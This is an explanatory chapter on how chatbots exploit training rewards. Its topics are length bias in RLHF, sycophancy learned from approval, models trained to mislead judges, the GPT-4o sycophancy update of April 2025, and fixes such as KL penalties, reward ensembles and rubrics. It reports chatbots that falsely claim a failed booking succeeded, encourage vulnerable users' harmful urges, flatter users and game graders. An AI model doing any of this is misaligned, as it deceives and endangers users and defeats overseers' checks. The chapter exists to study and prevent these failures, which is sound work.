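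Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They took models with 7 billion parameters that already gave reasonable answers and trained them further on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on a technical forum, and RLCD uses preferences that a language model generated. In every case, the answers became longer and the reward went up. (Lengths below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

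The researchers then grouped the answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compared the rewards within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so almost all the gain came from longer answers.

| Preferences | Length before | Length after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
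|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from after training were similar in length to those from before. The share was 15 per cent in another run, where a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point.

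The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. For the final column, Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and used a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when the answer is exactly $L$ tokens long, and $L$ was 156 for WebGPT. Training on this reward worked about as well as training on a reward model learned from thousands of preferences.

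The judges were language models, which may themselves prefer long answers. The researchers accept that this is possible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because training on the length formula improved something besides length. When they had the original model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and picked the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons. The trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent.

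They suspect the reason is the penalty for moving away from the original model. Repetitive padding would bring a large penalty, so the model may have had to add content instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53 per cent. Similarly, the Breakout agent that received +1 at every step probably had to play the game to last.

The reward models learned a strong preference for longer answers from data that favoured them only slightly. On WebGPT, always guessing that people preferred the longer answer would be right 55.7 per cent of the time. Yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it predicted people's choices only 61.5 per cent of the time. The preference became stronger because most of the comparisons were hard to learn from, and the few easy ones tended to favour the longer answer.

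Newer models vary more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five language models judge an answer against a padded version of it. Three of them, including a Llama model, tended to favour the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. All four were good at recognising when a longer answer really was more complete. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics. The model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution 84 per cent of the time when it was the wordy one but only 50 per cent when it was the concise one. Four others were biased against length and did better when the correct solution was concise. The accuracy of one of these fell from 81 to 56 per cent when the correct solution was wordy.

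Answers also don't always get longer during training. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a method that rewards an answer for how well another model can work out the question from it, so padding helps only if it stays on topic. The researchers saw no matching growth in length as their models improved.

Many of these results show only that answers got longer or that a judge has a bias. A long answer wastes some of the reader's time, but it may also be more informative. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 used more words than necessary about half the time on some tasks, even though it was told to be concise. It also cites evidence that language-model judges prefer long answers even when those answers are wrong. This bias is more serious if the judgements are used as a training reward.

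Experiments on readers provide more direct evidence of harm. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. That makes users more likely to act on a mistake. The effect of length may also depend on whether people read or hear the answer. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that longer explanations helped people spot errors when reading but made them worse at it when listening.

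### How far the comparison with the games holds

In both games and conversations, lasting longer often goes with doing well, but it's possible to last longer without doing well. Better Breakout agents have longer games, and the judges in Li and colleagues' study preferred the chatbot that had longer conversations. But a Breakout player can also prolong a game by never serving the ball, and two chatbots can prolong a conversation by asking each other's age.

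Rewarding a chatbot for long conversations with people is closer to Space Invaders than to Breakout, because a user who gets nothing from the chatbot can close the app, much as the aliens kill an idle player. A long conversation is therefore some evidence of quality. A long answer is weaker evidence, because the chatbot alone controls its length. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar difference between rewarding what a chatbot does and rewarding how users respond. A chatbot trained to ask questions easily did so, but the one trained to get more words out of users wasn't the best at getting them.

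A chatbot can also influence whoever decides when the episode ends, which a Space Invaders agent can't do. For example, it can reply manipulatively when a user says goodbye. In Laidlaw and colleagues' terms, conversation length may correlate well with satisfaction as long as the chatbot behaves normally. But data from normal conversations would contain little evidence about how the two are related when the chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving.

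Long conversations are not always a sign of a flawed reward, though. A lonely person may want a long talk, whereas nobody wants idle frames of Breakout for their own sake. A record of the conversation shows its length but not whether the user was glad of it, so an operator who sees conversations double in length can't tell from this alone whether the chatbot has improved.

The end of an episode is also less clear. Rewarding the length of a single session is like ending a training episode at each lost life, because the chatbot gets no credit if the user comes back the next day. Retention after thirty days covers a longer period, but it counts a user who returns out of habit the same as one who benefits.

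Every game of Breakout starts with the same wall, so a researcher can test one policy after another from the same position, but a chatbot's users don't return to their starting state. By the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants had changed how they saw AI, and those with the relationship-seeking versions thought of it relatively more as a friend than as a tool. A researcher who wants to compare the effects of two chatbots over a month therefore needs two groups of people who haven't used either.

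## What happens when a chatbot is rewarded for approval?

A chatbot rewarded for approval usually becomes more helpful, but it can also learn to agree with people who are wrong and to hide its own mistakes. How often this happens depends on how well the people giving approval can judge its answers. Researchers still disagree about how much of the flattery in today's chatbots comes from this reward rather than from earlier training.

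Approval is in one respect a better reward than length, because it depends on what a reader thought of the answer. A chatbot gets no reward for padding that the reader dislikes. But a reader can like an answer that is false or harmful.

### From choices to a reward

Developers usually turn approval into a reward through RLHF, which works like this:

1. They train a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text (*pretraining*), then to imitate example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*).
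2. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
3. A program fits a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula that the Atari researchers used.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Nobody reads most of the answers in the last step. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, therefore distinguish three rewards:

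- The *true reward* might be whether the answer is correct, which may take several experts with no time limit to establish.
- The *human reward* is the approval of one person with a few minutes to spare.
- The *training reward* is the reward model's prediction of that approval.

If a chatbot exploits only the reward model's mistakes, it writes answers that people dislike, so a developer can notice the problem by reading a few. A chatbot that exploits people's mistakes is harder to catch, because the developer is likely to make the same ones. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object fooled its raters in this way.

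A person comparing two answers about a medicine can see which is clearer and more confident, but may not know which is true. Their rating also can't reflect what happens later. A user may click thumbs-up when a chatbot praises a bad business plan, then lose money on the plan a year later.

### Sycophancy in preference data

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, an assistant's accuracy could fall by up to 27 per cent. These models are long out of date, but the researchers' investigation of the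 cause is still relevant.

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human choices that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then predicted people's choices with

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that people seem to give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly, about as many as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters.

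Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether people chose it. But no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

A preference this small can still have a large effect on a chatbot. If $\beta$ is the strength of RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and one answer earns $\Delta r$ more reward than another, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty satisfies

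$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Suppose people choose the agreeable answer 56 per cent of the time when everything else is equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this implies a reward difference of about 0.24. If the original model agrees with a mistaken user 20 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises the odds of agreeing from 0.25 to about 2.8, so the trained model agrees about 74 per cent of the time.

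The 20 per cent and the value of $\beta$ are invented, and the calculation assumes that the answers differ only in agreeableness. If the honest answer gets an equal bonus for being truthful, the two bonuses cancel and training changes nothing. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general case and gives conditions under which preference data skew the reward, which then shifts the model's behaviour.

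Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the preference model behind Claude 2 would score agreement above honesty. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they compared a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the misconception against an honest one. The sycophantic answer scored higher 95 per cent of the time when the honest answer corrected the user without explaining why. When the honest answer did explain, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

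Crowd workers also mostly preferred the honest answer with an explanation, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access. They were judging somebody else's mistaken belief, and a user who holds the belief would probably be a worse judge.

### Answers that fool the judges

A chatbot can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to see. Wen and colleagues tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote short programs. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

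The researchers tried two training rewards for the reading task. The general one came from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the specific one came from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this rule because people checking code tended to write only a few simple tests.

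The judges were 35 people hired online for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
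| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. Each question had only two possible answers, and with the specific reading reward, the judges ended up doing worse than random guessing.

When the trained reading model was wrong, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that judges found hard to read, so they relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models were correct more often and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward had caused the misleading behavior.

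These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They repeated one of the experiments with the bugs fixed and found no evidence for the original claims. The numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, although the other experiments were not repeated. In the ICLR Blogposts version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues add that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

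### Training on users' feedback

Companies can also collect approval from a chatbot's users, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This feedback is free, and it comes from the person the answer was meant for. But that person may want a particular answer more than a paid rater would, and the chatbot has more information about that person than about a rater.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give negative feedback when told about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to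 talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use. Some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the urge, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their urges, while still treating everyone else appropriately.

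A chatbot can adapt its reply to whatever the conversation reveals about the user, so it earns the highest average reward by giving each kind of user the reply that kind of user rewards. Having 98 sensible users out of 100 doesn't protect the other two if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart.

It also makes the problem hard to detect. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A test that doesn't include susceptible users won't trigger the behaviour the chatbot has learned.

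Williams and colleagues used feedback from a language model instead of real users, and they chose situations in which they expected trouble. They also had another model write descriptions implying that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although they report that the exact difference between the two groups didn't matter. The experiments show that a training method can find and exploit a small group of users if they reward harmful replies, but not how many real users reward such replies.

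### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case came a few months later. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. The chatbot answered, "That's incredibly powerful."

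OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

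The company had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

- Its standard evaluations, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

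OpenAI released the update because users in a trial responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering chatbot does better in both training and the trial. Brown and colleagues had the same problem in Beam Rider, where the learned reward gave too high a score to the agent trained on it.

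On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and this took about 24 hours. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The episode is good evidence that a widely used chatbot can become much more sycophantic after its training changes, but weaker evidence about which change was responsible. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

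### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer chatbots vary widely in how often they give in to users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement. They counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or caution, and failure rates ranged from 0.18 per cent to 47.88 per cent. The models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and older ones such as GPT-4o.

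On average, the models agreed inappropriately 34 per cent of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of the time with users who welcomed it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to information about the user, not how often the problem occurs in practice.

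*FIGS* (2026) tests more recent models in conversations of several turns. Out of 390 conversations, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 81 failures of the most severe kind, GPT-5.6 Sol had 50, and GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 12 each. The benchmark also measures whether a model gives emotional support when the user has good reason to expect it. A prompt that told the models to stick to the facts cut Gemini's most severe failures from 81 to 1, but raised its rate of failing to give warranted support from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A model can therefore have a low sycophancy rate because it withholds support even when support is warranted.

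Newer models aren't always less sycophantic than the ones they replace. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was small but statistically clear, and 3.0 was not reliably different from 2.0.

These studies measure different things, so their figures can't be combined into a trend from Claude 1.3 to GPT-6 Astra. Even a simple test, such as whether a model changes its answer after a user objects, can be misleading, because the model might also have changed its answer if the user had only asked it to continue. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, pairs each objection with a control conversation that differs only in the user's line.

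### How much of the blame belongs to approval

Approval is also useful evidence of an answer's quality. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and people in Sharma and colleagues' data favoured truthful answers. People rate chatbots as more useful after RLHF, though these ratings rely on the same kind of judgement that the training uses as its reward.

Some evidence avoids this circularity. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, had it write many answers about each misconception, and let Claude 2's preference model pick the best. This made the chosen answers more truthful, as judged by whether they refuted the misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75 per cent of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when a perfect judge picked from the same number of answers.

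People's preference for agreement may also be more reasonable than it looks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three sets of human choices. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which includes raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases in which the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

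That isn't always true. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect of approval therefore depends on who gives it and what they are judging. Even if a rater agrees only with correct claims, a reward model may learn to favor agreement without learning to check the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on these choices, so they didn't test whether this happens.

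Researchers trained chatbots on the approval of an AI judge. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, then had Claude write marking instructions for each. Some of the instructions favoured sycophancy even though nobody had mentioned it. Those for supportiveness, for example, penalised answers that challenged the user's position. For every value, a small Llama model trained to satisfy the instructions became more sycophantic than one trained on the opposite instructions, but the average difference was only 3 percentage points. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, the model trained to satisfy the instructions was more sycophantic than its opposite for some values and less for others.

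The strongest evidence that approval isn't the main cause of sycophancy comes from models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compares these copies for three families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average rate of sycophancy across the three families.

| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
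|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the rate in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when one model trained on answers that a program could check, a stage that doesn't use human approval.

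Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 already showed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. During reinforcement learning, it became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. They argued that training with a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed this behavior.

Yang and colleagues' results are limited evidence about RLHF. The preference stage in their models used methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model to score new answers, so it may have put less pressure on the models than RLHF does. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger chatbots that had already been through preference training. A model that imitates their answers could pick up sycophancy that those chatbots had learned from human approval.

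Comparing training stages shows when sycophancy appears, but separating its causes requires changing one at a time. For pretraining and fine-tuning, this would mean using example answers written only by people. For approval, it would mean training two copies of the same model that differ only in the reward, as Wen and colleagues tried to do with true correctness as one of the rewards. Testing changes separately can still miss the effect of combining them. Each of OpenAI's April changes had looked beneficial until OpenAI combined them.

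## How can a reward for conversation be made harder to exploit?

Developers can make a reward for conversation harder to exploit by limiting how much training changes the chatbot's behavior and by finding the reward's mistakes before the chatbot learns to exploit them. Most known fixes reduce or delay exploitation but don't end it. They are also hard to evaluate because conversation has no game score, so researchers usually treat a larger language model's judgments as correct.

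### Keeping the chatbot close to where it started

The usual repair leaves the reward alone and limits how hard the chatbot optimises it. During RLHF, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance with the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

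For each answer $y$ that the trained model writes to a prompt $x$, the KL divergence compares the answer's probability under that model with its probability under the reference model, the version from before this training, then averages the logarithms of the ratios. The divergence is 0 if the model hasn't changed, and log 1,000, or about 6.9, if it always gives an answer that the reference model gave one time in 1,000. The model trains on the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so an answer that the reference model would hardly ever write needs a much higher reward to make up for the penalty.

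Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as the distance grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of answers with the gold model and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

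The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. This is *reward-model over-optimisation*. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left-hand formula is for a chatbot that writes $n$ answers and sends the one the proxy scores highest, as the Chai app did with four. The right-hand formula is for reinforcement learning. In both, $\alpha$ reflects how much the proxy helps at first and $\beta$ how quickly its errors reduce that gain (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the penalty). The left-hand formula gives a peak in quality at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and no remaining gain at twice that distance. The right-hand formula puts the point where the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance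 of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the left-hand formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they went up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. The gold score of a chatbot with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as that of one with 1.2 billion. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger networks often did more damage with the same flawed reward.

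Although the penalty is popular, Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments. When they added it, the gold score still depended only on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

To stop in the right place, a developer has to know where the peak is, and that depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on the true gain $\Delta$ in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

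$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and even the best of that many random draws from a bell curve isn't very far above the average.

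The limit implies that $K$ should grow with the logarithm of $M$. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ should rise by only about 2.3 units of divergence, and moving further risks over-optimisation. The limit also implies sharply diminishing returns from data. If the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

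Staying close to the reference model has two weaknesses that a better choice of $K$ won't fix. First, it doesn't penalise the reference model's own faults, and in the open models whose training stages are all published, most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Second, KL divergence measures how unusual an answer is, regardless of how harmful it is. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage the harmful urges of 2 per cent of its users. If it always gave those users an answer that the reference model gave one time in 1,000, and treated everyone else as before, its average divergence would be only about 0.14.

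### Taking length out of the reward

When developers know that a reward favours something irrelevant, they can try to remove it. For length, the simplest correction is

$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r - \lambda \times \text{length}$$

Evaluations need a similar correction, or a chatbot can rise in a ranking by writing longer answers. One method is to add a term for the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula, fit the formula to many comparisons, and then calculate how often the chatbot would win if the answers were equally long. Suppose a chatbot wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and 0.3 of that comes from the length term. Its length-controlled win rate is then about 53 per cent. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in Atari by showing raters clips of equal length.

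The hard part is choosing $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues describe two ways length can distort a reward model's scores. Longer answers may be better up to a point, but the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond that point. Or length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. In either case, a penalty that is too small leaves some incentive to pad, and one that is too large encourages the chatbot to leave out useful information, much as a large penalty per step encourages an Atari agent to lose its lives quickly.

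The correction also leaves the reward's other mistakes in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests it in methods that learn straight from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It changed the balance between win rate and divergence, but it didn't relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as length, and so did models with a tighter limit on divergence. Keeping a chatbot close to its reference model may therefore make length a bigger problem. (GPT-4 decided the win rates, so its own taste in length could have affected these results.)

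### Collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes

A reward model is least reliable on answers unlike any that people have compared, and the chatbot writes more of these as training changes it. Developers can therefore train in rounds. After each round, people compare the chatbot's latest answers, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. If the chatbot covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in each, its final gold score is

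$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of working in rounds. Each doubling of the number of rounds, such as from one to two or from two to four, adds $0.69\beta d$, so each additional round adds less than the one before. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when rounds are very short.

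The best evidence comes from Atari games, where Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward predictor. Brown and colleagues corrected their Breakout reward by adding just two ranked games.

However, new comparisons can only correct mistakes that the people making them notice. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, each round reinforces that preference in the reward model. Fresh feedback from users may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025. Gao and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this kind of failure, because the model that supplied the labels was also the standard for judging the answers.

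### Using disagreement between reward models

Several reward models that learned from the same comparisons, but started from different random settings, tend to agree on familiar answers and disagree on strange ones. A developer can use the disagreement as a warning. In this invented example, five reward models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
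| Strange | 4.0, 3.8, 0.5, 3.5, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

A chatbot trained on the average of the five models' scores would learn to give the strange answer, while one trained on the lowest score would learn to give the ordinary one. With the lowest score, an exploit earns a high reward only if all five models overrate it.

Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles like this, or deliberately pessimistic estimates, reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of one of these studies that reward-model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles are limited because models trained on the same data share mistakes. If the comparisons favour long answers, all five models will probably favour them too, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that their scores are reliable.

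Pessimism can also penalise good behaviour for being unfamiliar, as it did with Brown and colleagues' best Breakout agent. A chatbot trained this way may avoid a better kind of answer because it is new.

### Rubrics, principles and checkable answers

Instead of asking which answer is better overall, developers can write down what a good answer should contain. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight $w_k$. A language model acts as the grader and marks each criterion $s_k$ as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

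$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for explaining that the dose depends on weight, 3 for saying when to get urgent help and 2 for clear language. An answer that explains the dose clearly but never mentions urgent help earns 7 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a question with a checkable answer is the simplest case, where correctness is the rubric's only criterion. When only some prompts have checkable answers, developers can use rubric rewards for some prompts and correctness checks for others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which this mixture worked better than either kind of reward alone.

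People can read and debate a rubric, but not the inside of a reward model. A rubric can still be wrong, as when Claude's marking instructions for supportiveness favoured sycophancy. Checkable answers don't prevent gaming either, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found more gaming in models trained on them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two ways grading by rubric can fail. The grader may give credit that an answer hasn't earned, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

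| Grader and subject | Undeserved credit before training (share of all criteria) | New credit that the panel rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 15–21% |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, the model with the weak grader was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model with the strong grader improved until the end of training.

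Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds, which were about equally common: accepting part of a requirement as the whole, giving credit for something the answer only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the right one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same.

A better grader couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, even with the strong grader, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on whether an answer included particular statements, which favoured long answers even though length was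 not a criterion. The trained model therefore wrote longer answers packed with claims, and became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. It could meet a safety criterion, for example, by adding a stock line about seeing a doctor.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubrics less predictable. Their program ignores a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at every training step, so the same trick may not be rewarded every time. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair.

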